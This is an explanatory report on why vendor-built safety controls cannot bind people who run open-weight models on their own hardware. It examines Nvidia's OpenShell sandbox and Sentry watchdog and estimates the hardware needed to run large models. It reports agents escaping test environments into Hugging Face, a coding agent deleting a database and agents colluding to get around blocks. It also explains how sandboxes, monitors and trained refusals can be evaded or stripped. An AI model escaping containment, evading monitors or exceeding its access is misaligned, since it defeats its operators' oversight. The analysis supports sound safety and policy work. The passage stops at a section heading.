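# Open-weight models on user-controlled hardware and the limits of vendor-built AI safety controls

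## Where a safety control can sit and who can switch it off

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download because its developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Meta and OpenAI in the United States have released such models. Many of the measures AI companies use against harm are outside the weights, including filters that check requests and answers, monitoring for abuse, account bans, and sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what software can reach. These measures are called deployment-level safeguards because they operate around a model while it runs. Some are built into chips, firmware or software by the vendor, the company that sells those products. Someone who has downloaded a model can run it on a machine that has none of these safeguards. Hall, in *China’s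 open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, connected the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models with this limit shortly before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to discuss AI safety.

### Weights, and what it takes to run them

A language model generates text through arithmetic done by a program called inference software. The program turns the existing text into numbers, combines them with the model's weights through many rounds of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for every possible next fragment of text. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights are large but otherwise ordinary files, and running a model means loading them into a machine's memory and starting the program. The biggest models need far more memory than a laptop has, but no step requires contact with the developer, so a downloaded copy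 works just as well offline.

A closed model runs on the provider's computers, which receive the user's request and send back only the answer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out a scale of access to models. Its closed levels range from models no outsider can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces (APIs), to interfaces that let customers fine-tune a model, meaning train it further. Examples at these levels include Claude 4 and GPT-5. From the next level on, where the report places Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1, developers release the weights.

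Downloading a model also changes who its operator is, meaning who runs it and sets the rules it runs under. The operator of a closed service is the provider or a host it has approved, while the operator of a downloaded copy is the person who downloaded it. Many open-weight models are also available as hosted services, and a customer who uses one that way is subject to the host's rules, just as with a closed model. "Open-weight" describes what people can do with a model, which may differ from how a given user accesses it.

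### Open weights, open source and the licence

Journalists and companies often call these models "open source", usually wrongly. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires the weights, the software used to prepare the training data and train the model, and whatever training data the developer can legally share. Volunteers who checked existing models against the definition found that Pythia and OLMo, two research models, met it, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not. Without the training data and code, researchers have a much harder time working out why a model behaves as it does, but a user needs only the weights and some inference software to run it without a filter.

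The licence determines what a downloader may legally do, and the popular permissive licences allow nearly everything. *Apache License 2.0* (2004), as listed by the software licence catalogue SPDX, grants a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable" right to copy, modify, sublicense and distribute the work. People who pass it on must include the licence, mark the files they changed and keep the existing copyright notices. They take the work without warranty and at their own risk. The licence doesn't restrict the purpose of use or require anyone to keep a safeguard in place. The MIT licence is shorter and gives much the same freedom. According to Snyk, a software security company, the main differences are that Apache requires a notice of major changes and deals explicitly with patents.

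Some developers, including Meta with Llama, put restrictions in their licences. Llama's restrictions are one reason Bengio and colleagues do not count it as open source. It isn't clear how much such terms achieve as a safety control, because the developer first has to find out that somebody broke them, and the Open Source Initiative leaves open whether copyright covers weights at all.

### From the weights up to the account

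A safety control can sit at any of eight places between the weights and the customer, and different people hold the switch at each.

Developers can build a safety control into a model's weights by training the model to refuse certain requests. Every copy of the model includes this safeguard, but anyone who holds the weights can change them, and researchers have repeatedly removed refusals through further training.

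**Inference software.** Inference software can include a filter that checks each prompt before the model processes it and each answer before the user sees it. The operator chooses which software to run, and so decides whether there is a filter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers can usefully publish such filters alongside their weights, but that users who have the model can trivially disable them.

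**Operating system.** A sandbox can stop an AI agent (a model that acts through other software) from opening files outside one folder. The machine's administrator can lift the restriction, but an ordinary user account cannot. An agent running under an ordinary account cannot lift it either, unless it finds a flaw.

**Firmware** is the low-level software stored in a device. It can, for example, refuse to start an operating system that lacks an approved cryptographic signature. Whoever holds the signing key, typically the vendor, can issue a changed version. Owners may be able to turn the check off in a settings menu, depending on the device, and they can always buy a different device.

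**Chip.** A circuit on the chip can sign a statement about which hardware and software a machine is using (attestation). Nobody can redesign the circuit after manufacture, so the vendor's choices last longest here. But the signed statement restricts use only if an outside party demands it and acts on what it shows. If chips could also limit their own use, someone would have to decide who may trigger the limit. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) calls for several countries to agree before anyone activates it, and for public logs, independent audits and expiry dates, because a government could otherwise use the mechanism for censorship or repression.

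**Network.** A firewall, or a separate processor that handles a server's traffic, can block an agent from contacting unapproved addresses. The network's administrator sets the rules. These controls can restrict traffic in and out of the machine, but not what the model computes.

A hosting service that runs models for others can screen requests or decline to offer a model. Only the service can change that policy, but its customers can switch to another host. Sites that distribute weights, such as Hugging Face, can also take copies down.

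A provider can ban a customer's account, and only the provider can restore access. The customer may come back under another name if the provider does not check identities. A ban does not stop anyone from running a local copy of the model, because that requires no account.

For someone who has to use a particular machine, the controls deepest in the hardware are generally the hardest to escape. But someone who can choose another machine can avoid everything on this list except the training in the weights, without defeating any of the controls. OpenShell and Sentry, the components of Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform, have the same limit, however well they work on the machines where somebody installs them.

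### What a developer gives up on release

A developer that hosts its own model can monitor its use, limit the rate of requests, spot unusual activity, investigate abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. Toh and Jain (2026) list these controls in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* and add that the developer loses all of them for each downloaded copy. A developer that publishes weights and also runs its own service still keeps full control over the service.

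In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot roll back its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the same way. That model had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues compared the two cases. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but each operator would decide whether to install it.

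The loss also disrupts risk management plans written for closed models. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, helped write one such plan with Shanghai AI Lab, then adapted it to open weights with Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. They found that the plan's main measures for intermediate risk were checking customers' identity, restricting API inputs and outputs, and overseeing where customers deploy the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that all of these depend on the developer controlling the interface between user and model, which the developer gives up by releasing the weights. Labelling depends on the same control, because a provider can watermark everything its service generates, but someone with a local copy can leave the watermark out.

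Before release, a developer can still filter dangerous material out of the training data, or open access in stages and watch what happens. After release, it can look for modified versions on public sites and try to trace them by fingerprints embedded in the model, though Tse and colleagues describe such monitoring as underdeveloped. They also see the developer's absence as one of the advantages of open-weight models. A hospital can keep patient records on its own premises, a user without a reliable connection can work offline, and a security team can adapt a model to its own defences without depending on a supplier.

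### The central argument and what it assumes

Put together, these facts support a short argument about the reach of vendor-built controls.

1. A deployment-level safeguard acts only on computation that passes through it.
2. Anyone who has the weights of an open model can run it on a machine where that safeguard is absent.
3. The safeguard therefore binds only those operators who choose it, or whom somebody else makes use it.

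Step 1 is true more or less by definition. People can reasonably disagree about Step 2, because it holds only if a capable open model exists, suitable hardware is available, and no law or host intervenes.

How much a person gains by running an open model without safeguards depends partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the lead of the best closed models at less than a year on prominent benchmarks, and the estimates that Casper and colleagues cite range from 6 to 12 months. Someone running an open model without safeguards therefore has roughly the capabilities of last year's closed models. That is reassuring only if last year's models were not dangerous, and Casper and colleagues note that developers of closed models were already reporting in 2025 that theirs were approaching critical risk thresholds. A better test is marginal risk,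 the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and other tools. A model that matches what is easily available elsewhere adds little, but Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of small, individually acceptable increases in risk can add up to a large one.

Hardware is a real obstacle to running the largest open-weight models. Tse and colleagues expect the misuse of frontier open-weight models to come mostly from well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning the largest ones takes substantial computing power and expertise. They also describe how a professional team could strip out the safeguards once and publish the result for less skilled people to download. Those people would still need enough memory to run the model, and if they rented a machine to get it, the model would again be running on a host's hardware.

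Hosting sites and governments can restrict access to model weights. Removing a model from a site such as Hugging Face puts a significant barrier in front of casual malicious users, according to Bengio and colleagues, though a determined person can still find a copy that someone saved or posted elsewhere. Toh and Jain propose that governments go further, with regulators sorting AI systems into three tiers and banning public downloads of weights in the highest. This would undercut step 2 for future models but would not affect copies already in circulation. Toh and Jain also report that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that closing access on its own pushes the security problem into places where it is harder to see and govern. It proposes combining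 software safeguards, hardware checks and institutional oversight.

Even if all three assumptions hold, vendor-built controls can still be useful, because many users have neither the skill nor any reason to remove a safeguard. Closed services are also vulnerable. Researchers have used a provider's own fine-tuning interface to remove a closed model's protections, but Toh and Jain stress that the provider can detect such an attempt and cut off access.

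### Three actors whom the debate often merges

Whether the argument matters depends on whom the safeguard is meant to restrain. It could be a company's own agent, a person who wants to do harm, or a model that works against the people running it. A control that works very well for a company keeping its own agent in check can do nothing to stop a person who wants to do harm.

A company whose coding agent might delete a database by mistake installs the sandbox itself and wants to keep it. Its ability to switch the sandbox off is no more of a flaw than a factory owner's ability to unbolt the guard from a saw. The company is more likely to run into trouble through carelessness. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. Fixes for an open-weight model help only the operators who install them.

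On a closed service, the provider stands between the model and a user who wants to cause harm. A user who downloads the model is also its operator, and so controls every deployment-level safeguard meant to restrain them. This is the case the central argument was made for, and the argument fully applies here.

A model may also act against its operator, for instance when an agent tries to break out of its sandbox or evade monitoring. Here the operator wants the control to hold, but the software may be able to defeat it. Deeper controls are harder to defeat. An agent that has gained administrator rights on a server can rewrite a filter on that server, but it will have more difficulty reaching one that runs on a separate processor with its own credentials. Open weights do not obviously make such behaviour more likely. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks because they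 found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than proprietary release does. That seems fair when comparing equally careful operators of open and proprietary models. But a careless operator with a downloaded model can run an agent with no containment at all, and neither the developer nor the vendor would know.

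## Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform

On 28 September 2026 Nvidia, which supplies most of the chips that large AI models run on, released the Open Agent Safety Platform, a set of tools for controlling AI agents. One part, OpenShell, is an open-source program that runs each agent in a sandbox and enforces rules about what the agent may reach. The other, Sentry, is a design for a watchdog that runs on a separate processor in the same server and can cut an agent off. Several AI companies had recently disclosed that their agents had broken out of test environments and into systems they had no permission to enter, and Nvidia (2026) gave these incidents as the reason for the platform in its launch post.

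The post compares agents with web pages in the 1990s, which could run code on a visitor's computer and steal information. Browsers responded by isolating each page in a sandboxed tab, so nobody had to rely on web developers' good intentions. Nvidia wants to isolate agents in the same way. The comparison also shows a limit of sandboxing, since a tab protects the user from a web page but doesn't stop the user from doing harm with the browser or installing a different one.

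### One request on its way to the model

Suppose a company runs a coding agent on a server that has both parts of the platform, and asks the agent to fix a bug. The agent reads source files, sends them to a model with a question, receives a proposed change and applies it.

The controls are in place before the agent starts. The operator writes a policy, a plain text file listing what the agent may use. A program called the gateway, which manages many sandboxes, passes the policy to the supervisor, a program that manages a single sandbox. According to Nvidia's *How OpenShell Works*, the supervisor closes off the ways the agent could gain administrator rights, then launches the agent.

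**Sandbox.** When the agent tries to open a source file, the kernel (the core of the operating system) checks the policy and blocks access if the file is outside the permitted folders. The kernel also blocks certain dangerous operations altogether. According to Nvidia's product page, *OpenShell*, these limits still apply when the agent runs code it has just written or starts other programs. The operator can change the network rules while the agent works, but must create a new sandbox to loosen the file rules.

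**Supervisor.** The agent now sends the files and its question to the model. The request must pass through the supervisor, which blocks any model service that the policy does not list. The agent holds only a placeholder for the service's access key, and the supervisor substitutes the real key once the request has passed the checks. The supervisor treats requests to other services the same way. For some kinds of traffic, it can also tell reading from writing, so the company could let the agent read bug reports but not delete them.

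A data processing unit (DPU) is a separate processor that handles a server's network and storage traffic. Nvidia's current DPU, BlueField-4, has a 64-core processor, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia reveals BlueField-4 DPU, packed with 64-Core Grace CPU*. In Vera Rubin POD, Nvidia's design for a large AI installation, the agent's request passes through a BlueField-4 on its way to the model. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* explains that this position lets Sentry watch the agent independently, enforce its own access rules, and quarantine an agent that tries to cross its software boundary. Nvidia says this takes milliseconds.

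The request then reaches the model, which sends an answer back to the agent. Whatever the agent does next has to pass the same checks. OpenShell restricts what an agent can do with the model's answers but doesn't alter the model's weights, so a model that would answer a harmful question outside the sandbox would also answer it inside.

### What each part needs

OpenShell runs on a wide range of ordinary computers. Nvidia's *Support Matrix* (2026), which predates the launch, does not list any Nvidia chip as a requirement. In the launch coverage, however, Nellis (2026) reported for Reuters in *Nvidia releases AI safety software* that OpenShell uses hardware features of Nvidia's central processors, and that Nvidia was working with Arm and Intel to make sure it also works on theirs. Both accounts can be right, because Nvidia has optimised OpenShell for its Vera processors, but the basic isolation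 comes from the Linux kernel, which also runs on other companies' chips.

Sentry is much more demanding because it needs a BlueField-4. At first, only Nvidia's own servers offered it, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch*. A Bloomberg report, published in The Straits Times as *Nvidia debuts system designed to stop AI agents from going awry*, called both OpenShell and Sentry open source. HotHardware uses the term only for OpenShell and describes Sentry as a hardware-based reference design, meaning a plan from which others can build a system. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* gives the version and licence of the release.

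| | OpenShell | Sentry |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | x86 or Arm under Linux; Apple Silicon under macOS; x86 under Windows, experimentally | BlueField-4 DPU |
| Other requirements | A Linux kernel with the seccomp security function, plus Docker, Podman, Kubernetes or a virtual machine | Nvidia's DOCA software for DPUs |
| Nvidia hardware required | No | Yes |
| Available at launch | Version 0.1.0, free to use and modify under the Apache 2.0 licence | An optional reference design, only on Nvidia's own servers according to HotHardware |
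| Position in November 2026 | Releases in the 0.1 series, with new isolation functions, according to Nvidia | Nvidia still presented the platform that includes it as a reference design |

Almost anyone can install the software part of the platform, but the machine's administrator can remove it. The part that is harder to bypass exists only in servers with particular Nvidia equipment, so someone who runs an open-weight model on a desktop is unlikely to encounter Sentry.

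### Containing a company's own agent

The platform is most useful to a company that wants to restrict what its own agent can do. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents* (2026) describes how, earlier that year, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude deleted a company's entire database in nine seconds. Giving the agent read-only access to the database would have prevented this. Software outside the agent would have enforced this limit, so it would have worked even if the model had misunderstood or ignored its instructions.

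Someone would still have had to write the right policy in advance. Earlence Fernandes, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, called the platform a "step in the right direction" in an Associated Press report published by ETV Bharat, *Nvidia Unveils Security Platform To Stop AI Agents From Going Rogue* (2026). He then asked what a good policy would be. An agent needs access to real resources to be useful, and he considers it difficult to determine the minimum access it needs.

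OpenShell's policy prover addresses part of this problem. The operator sets a boundary, and the prover uses formal logic either to establish that a proposed policy's permissions stay within it or to identify a specific action that would exceed it. This can reveal mistakes that a human reader would easily miss, such as a connected service that brings more access than the operator realised. Justin Boitano, Nvidia's vice president for enterprise AI, went further and claimed that developers can "formally verify" that an agent has enough authority for its job "and no more". But the prover can only compare a policy with a boundary that somebody has already chosen, so it cannot determine how much authority the job requires, which is the question Fernandes raised.

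Agents can also ask for more access while they work, and a reviewer decides whether to grant it. Nvidia tested this process with agents that tried to obtain permission to write to a protected code repository. The test ran for nine hours, split into ten half-hour sessions and two two-hour sessions. As Biometric Update reported, an AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one malformed proposal that included write permission. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent changed the repository. This illustrates why a fixed check should follow an AI reviewer's judgement. However, the test was short, involved a single repository, and was run by the company that makes the product. The result concerns only OpenShell, so it provides no evidence about Sentry.

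Outside assessments of earlier versions found the isolation sound but the scope narrow. Trend Micro (2026), a security company, examined the version that Nvidia showed in March and praised Nvidia for enforcing the rules where the agent cannot influence them. It also pointed out that OpenShell did not examine the meaning of permitted messages. If the policy allowed an agent to contact a billing service, OpenShell would pass on the request regardless of its content. Trend Micro described this as a limit of the tool's purpose, not a design flaw. Tigera's *NVIDIA OpenShell Secures the Agent. Who Governs the Fleet?* reported that Nvidia's documentation then listed communication between agents, agent identity and authentication as outside OpenShell's scope. Both companies sell products for the kinds of gaps they describe, although Tigera took its list from Nvidia.

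Nvidia addressed some of these gaps at the launch. It now says Sentry can verify an agent's identity and delegated authority. Ali Golshan, Nvidia's senior director of AI software, told reporters that the tools can also detect when agents work together to get around a block on one of them, according to Nellis.

Sentry matters most when a model works against its operator, because Sentry runs on a separate processor that, Nvidia says, the agent cannot reach. If the DPU is also on the only path to the model, cutting that path leaves the agent unable to plan its next step, since it relies on the model for each new decision. The design is strong on paper, but its effectiveness will depend on how reliably Sentry recognises misbehaviour, and HotHardware noted that Nvidia had given few details about threat detection and containment.

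### The operator writes the policy

The platform does not stop a person who downloads an open-weight model to do harm. That person can choose not to install OpenShell, use a machine that doesn't have it, or install it and write a policy that allows whatever they want to do. The last option works even on a machine built entirely from Nvidia parts, because Nvidia leaves the policy to the operator.

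Operators define the files, networks, tools, processes and credentials an agent can use, according to an Nvidia blog post quoted in ITPro's *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack*. Nvidia's *Which agent sandbox enforces individual least-privilege policies per agent* (2026) states that each sandbox gets its own policy file or inherits a default one. OpenShell denies any access the policy doesn't grant, which protects operators who forget to restrict something, but an operator can still deliberately grant everything.

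The policy prover also would not stop an operator from using an agent to attack someone else's network. It checks a policy against what Nvidia's product page calls "operator-defined boundaries". If the operator set boundaries wide enough to allow the attack, the prover could correctly confirm that the agent's permissions stayed within them. The operator could also rewrite any part of OpenShell, since the Apache licence permits modification for any purpose.

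Nvidia would have no way of finding out if an operator wrote a dangerous policy. Nvidia's *Which AI agent sandbox runs fully on-premise with auditable policy-as-code* (2026) states that no component of OpenShell reports to Nvidia or any other outside service, and that all logs stay within the operator's network. According to the product page, OpenShell can also run in air-gapped environments, where machines have no outside connection. These features suit organisations that are not allowed to share such records, but they also mean that Nvidia cannot refuse a dangerous policy or suspend the person who wrote it, as the provider of a closed service could.

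OpenShell also works with both open and closed models. In the March version, Trend Micro found no cryptographic proof that the model running behind the sandbox was the one the company had approved. That is a risk for the company because somebody might have swapped the model without its knowledge. A person seeking to cause harm might deliberately swap in a copy with its refusals removed. The sandbox would contain the altered copy just as it contained the original, within whatever limits that person had set.

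Some harmful uses hardly involve an agent's permissions. A model can write a fraudulent letter, for example, without opening a protected file or contacting a forbidden address. Sentry may be able to do more here, since its functions, as listed by HotHardware, include inspecting agents' reasoning. But on user-controlled hardware, the operator would again be the one who tells it which reasoning to treat as suspicious.

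The platform can restrain a harmful user when someone else controls it. A company may run the gateway and give its employees sandboxes under a policy they cannot edit. A cloud host could do something similar with Sentry, because the DPU is separate from the processor that runs the customer's software. The employee or customer would then face a real barrier, but only while using that machine. Nvidia does not require employers or hosts to impose these restrictions, so the barrier depends on their choosing to do so.

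### The claim about the Hugging Face breach

Nvidia promoted the platform by citing the best-known of the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Boitano told reporters that, "from what we know," the platform "could have stopped the breach if it was being used in frontier labs" to evaluate models early on. Nellis gives the remark in full, but opens his report with the stronger claim that the tools "would have stopped" the hack.

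Boitano's own claim is more careful, since it applies only if the platform had been running at the laboratory where the agents were, with a policy that matched what the test was supposed to allow. The design makes that claim plausible, because a test that needs no access to the wider internet can run in a sandbox that denies it, and an independent watchdog might still stop the agents if the sandbox fails. But the launch reports mention no outside test that reconstructed the incident and ran it against the platform. Nvidia's nine-hour experiment with the code repository was a different and easier case, and Sentry, on which the claim partly depends, was a new product.

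It was also unclear whether the laboratories would adopt the platform for this purpose. OpenAI, Google and Meta were not among the more than 100 launch partners. Anthropic was, and according to Tom's Hardware it is integrating OpenShell and BlueField with Claude Managed Agents, a product for its customers. When reporters asked whether OpenAI or Anthropic planned to monitor their training runs with the new system, Boitano referred them to the companies.

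Even if the claim is correct, it concerns a developer that wants to contain its own agents on its own machines. We can infer little from it about open-weight models that other people control.

### Safety as an engineering problem

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has made the platform part of a larger argument that escaped agents are an engineering problem. He compares containing them to making cars safer. He does not think developers should depend on a model to regulate itself or to pass alignment tests, which check whether its aims match those of its users. Because an agent may look for a way around an obstacle, he thinks its limits should be enforced from outside the agent, which requires better infrastructure. He has called the demands for regulation a "distraction", although Tom's Hardware reports that he does not reject regulation outright.

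He was blunter about the AI companies that wanted to slow down, telling CNN that if they believe they are out of control, they should "get the company under control" (quoted in The Week's *Nvidia’s new security platform launched to stop rogue AI agents*). Global News' *NVIDIA says its new platform will stop AI agents from going rogue* places him among those who would leave it to individual companies to make sure their models are safe for release.

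Part of this argument is strong. A limit that the kernel enforces doesn't depend on anyone's ability to read a model's intentions, and a company can install it today without waiting for a law or a treaty. Fernandes, who has no product to sell here, also wants more protection around the model. But he wants companies to keep working on alignment, with system controls as a safeguard for when a model misbehaves anyway.

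The comparison with cars supports Huang's case less well than it seems to. Engineers developed the seat belt, but many governments then required manufacturers to fit it and drivers to wear it. Engineering can determine how well a control like OpenShell works once someone has installed it, but not whether people who don't want it must have it anyway.

Tom's Hardware raised a related objection at the launch, arguing that the debate about rogue agents has largely overlooked the danger of people using powerful AI to do harm, and that nothing in Nvidia's platform appears to address it. It reported that cyberattacks involving blockchains had risen by 440 per cent since the release of Chinese open-source AI tools that will write malicious code. That figure is weak evidence, because the timing does not establish that the tools caused the rise. Even without it, the objection follows from the fact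 that the operator writes the policy.

Nvidia's later documentation does not extend the platform to this kind of misuse. Its November 2026 overview of OpenShell lists four threats: data theft, credential theft, unauthorised use of outside services, and attempts to gain higher privileges. In all four, the agent does the damage and OpenShell protects the operator. Nvidia came closest to addressing misuse in July, before the platform came out, when it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with Hugging Face, Dell, CrowdStrike and other companies. TechCentral.ie's *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance to improve AI safety* (2026) reported that the members favour open-weight systems because these strengthen collective defence and prevent power from becoming concentrated. The members may be right that open models help defenders enough to be worth the risks, but they are also accepting that attackers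 will have the models.

### Nvidia's commercial position

Nvidia has a financial interest in nearly every part of this debate. OpenShell is free, but Nvidia has optimised it for a processor it sells, and Sentry users have to buy a BlueField-4. Nvidia also sells much of the hardware used to train AI models and run downloaded ones. As Tom's Hardware points out, broad restrictions on AI or a halt in its development would probably reduce those sales. Nvidia therefore has much more to gain from safety measures that add infrastructure than from ones that limit what gets built.

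Nvidia also publishes its own open-weight models, under the name Nemotron, and announced new ones for long-running agents in June 2026. According to SecurityBrief, the software company Palantir is integrating Nemotron models into its systems, some of them air-gapped, where no one outside, including Nvidia, can observe how the models are used. A rule against releasing powerful weights could therefore affect Nvidia as a model developer as well as a chip seller.

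These interests do not make the platform worse at containing agents, and outsiders can read and test OpenShell's code. The interests are a better reason for caution about the broader claim that engineering makes regulation unnecessary, because Nvidia would gain if governments accepted that claim and examining the code cannot show whether it is true.

In September 2026 Nvidia also agreed to buy Hugging Face, for about $13 billion. The purchase would let Nvidia remove dangerous models from one of the main download sites for open-weight models, which it can't do through OpenShell or Sentry. Removing a model would make it harder to get for people who would never install Nvidia's safety software, but Bengio and colleagues expect determined users to find copies elsewhere. Nvidia would also have a commercial reason to keep as many models available as possible, since people who download them need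 hardware to run them on.

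## The machines that run open-weight models

Whether someone can run a downloaded model depends mainly on their machine's memory, and some models need thirty times as much as others. Alibaba Cloud's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters, or individual weights. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion. Mistral Large 4, the largest model from the French company Mistral, has about 1,050 billion, according to menow.fr's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4*. A good gaming computer can run the Qwen model. Few individuals own the equipment needed for the other two, but many could afford to rent it for a while.

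Mistral launched Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026 as a preview on its own service and promised to release the weights by the end of the month. On 29 October, it put the weights of an improved version on Hugging Face (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

### How much memory a model needs

The size of the weights in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, divided by 8. At 16 bits, a common precision for published models, Qwen's weights take 35 billion × 16 / 8 = 70 billion bytes, or 70 gigabytes (GB). Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 GB, and its professional RTX PRO 6000 has 96 GB, according to *Mistral-Small-3.2-24B-Instruct-2506*, a user-written model card on Hugging Face.

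Quantisation shrinks a model by storing its weights at lower numerical precision. At 4 bits, Qwen's weights take up 17.5 GB and fit on the gaming card.

| | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 35 billion | 550 billion | about 1,050 billion |
| Parameters used for each token | 3 billion | 55 billion | 52 billion |
| Weights at 16 bits | 70 GB | 1,100 GB | 2,100 GB |
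| Weights at 8 bits | 35 GB | 550 GB | 1,050 GB |
| Weights at 4 bits | 17.5 GB | 275 GB | 525 GB |
| Weights read for each token, at 4 bits | 1.5 GB | 27.5 GB | 26 GB |
| Suitable machine, at 4 bits | Gaming card or well-equipped laptop | Large workstation or multi-chip server | Multi-chip server |

The actual requirement is somewhat higher. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, stores an extra 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 weights, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per weight. That raises the requirement to about 309 GB for Nemotron and about 591 GB for Mistral. Developers also tend to leave the most sensitive parts of a model at higher precision, as Nvidia did with Nemotron.

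The machine also needs working memory. While a model writes, the inference software stores intermediate results for every token (fragment of text) in the conversation so that it doesn't have to compute them again. According to the hardware guide *Qwen3.6 35B A3B*, the 4-bit model needs about 19.4 GB in total for a conversation of some 8,000 tokens, which fits on a 24 GB graphics card or an Apple laptop with 36 GB. The intermediate results take 80 kilobytes per token, so they would need roughly 21 GB if a user filled the model's context of about 262,000 tokens. That is more than the weights need. A machine that can load a model may therefore still have too little memory for an agent that has to keep a large body of code in its context.

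### How fast it runs

All three models are mixtures of experts, which means that most of their parameters are split into groups called experts, and the model uses only a few of these at a time. Mistral Large 4 has 128 experts and uses four of them at each step, plus one that is always active, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The model uses different experts for different tokens, so the machine needs to hold all of them in memory but reads only a fraction for each token.

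When a model serves a single user, the chip usually spends more time fetching weights from memory than doing arithmetic with them. This gives a simple estimate of the top speed:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes of active weights read per token

Nvidia rates the RTX 5090's memory at 1,792 GB a second. Qwen uses 3 billion parameters per token, or 1.5 GB at 4 bits each, so the card could produce at most about 1,200 tokens a second. A B200, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, reads about 8,000 GB a second. Four of them dividing the work perfectly could reach about 1,160 tokens a second with Nemotron and 1,230 with Mistral. Mistral is slightly faster despite its size because it uses fewer parameters per token.

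Some descriptions of Mistral Large 4 give 49 billion active parameters instead of 52 billion. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, explains that the higher figure includes the embeddings and the output layer, which turn text into numbers and back. Using one figure rather than the other changes the speed estimate by about 6 per cent, much less than the gap between estimated and actual speeds.

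That gap can be large. Unsloth's *Qwen3.6 35B A3B NVFP4* gives speeds of 241 and 295 tokens a second for two 4-bit versions of the Qwen model running on different software. Even the faster one reads about 440 GB of weights a second, a quarter of the RTX 5090's rated bandwidth. Both still generate text far faster than anyone can read it.

The formula also applies only to one user at a time. A machine that handles many requests together can fetch weights once and use them for several requests. Unsloth's faster version produced more than 15,600 tokens a second in total this way. A busy hosting company therefore gets far more output from a chip than an individual who sends it one question at a time. This is a large part of why renting is cheap.

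### From a gaming card to a server

The claim that "anyone can run it" is close to the truth for the Qwen model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, put the price of an RTX 5090 at under $2,500 in 2025. The price may have changed since, but the 4-bit model also fits on older 24 GB cards. NVIDIA recommends the 4-bit model for the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer with 128 GB of memory that went on sale in October 2025 at $3,999. The Spark has ample memory for long conversations, but its memory bandwidth of 273 GB a second limits Qwen to about 180 tokens a second.

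Nvidia's recommendation comes from a guide to running an agent inside OpenShell with a local model, but an owner who skips the OpenShell steps still gets the model.

Nemotron 3 Ultra is beyond ordinary desktop computers. NVIDIA (2026) lists four B200 data-centre chips or eight of the older H100s among the minimum configurations in its model card. Eight H100s are probably needed because each has 80 GB of memory, so four would have 320 GB, which leaves almost nothing for working memory once the weights are loaded. NVIDIA's guide also recommends Nemotron for the DGX Station, a workstation built around a data-centre chip that can use the central processor's memory as well as its own. A research group or small company might own one, but few hobbyists would.

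Mistral Large 4 needs a server. Stanciuc reports that the quantised version runs on four B200 or newer B300 graphics processors. Four B200s, with about 180 GB each, have enough memory for its 591 GB of weights, but news.at points out that every example in Mistral's model card uses eight processors. Four may be enough only for shorter tasks. For the earlier and smaller Mistral Large 3, vLLM's guide *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, written for users of that popular inference program, recommends the 4-bit version on four B200s for contexts below 64,000 tokens and an 8-bit version on eight H200s for contexts of up to 256,000.

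A server with eight such chips typically costs several hundred thousand dollars. Much of that cost is memory, which by May 2026 made up nearly two-thirds of the component costs of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Cisco Talos, the network equipment company's security research arm, warns organisations that want to host their own models that buying the processors can take months and that most security teams lack people who know how to run them.

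Determined individuals link several ordinary machines, which is cheaper. *The Hardware Stood Still*, a newsletter piece by ailocal on running models at home, describes this as the real high end of local AI, because single consumer machines are still limited to 128 GB. In theory, three 128 GB machines could hold Nemotron at 4 bits and five could hold Mistral, but they would be slow. If each machine holds part of the model and they work one after another, the group reads weights no faster than one machine does, which at the Spark's bandwidth means about ten tokens a second for either model.

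Ten tokens a second is fast enough for a conversation but seriously limits an agent, which may need to write a million tokens during a long job. At that speed, writing them would take about 28 hours. The home set-up would therefore let someone use a very large model's knowledge, but make only limited use of its ability to do long automated work.

Running a model still takes far less hardware than training one. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia graphics processors in its own European data centres, Cornelißen reports, but a single server can run it. Thousands of organisations could afford to run a model that only a few companies and states could have built.

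### What quantisation costs in quality

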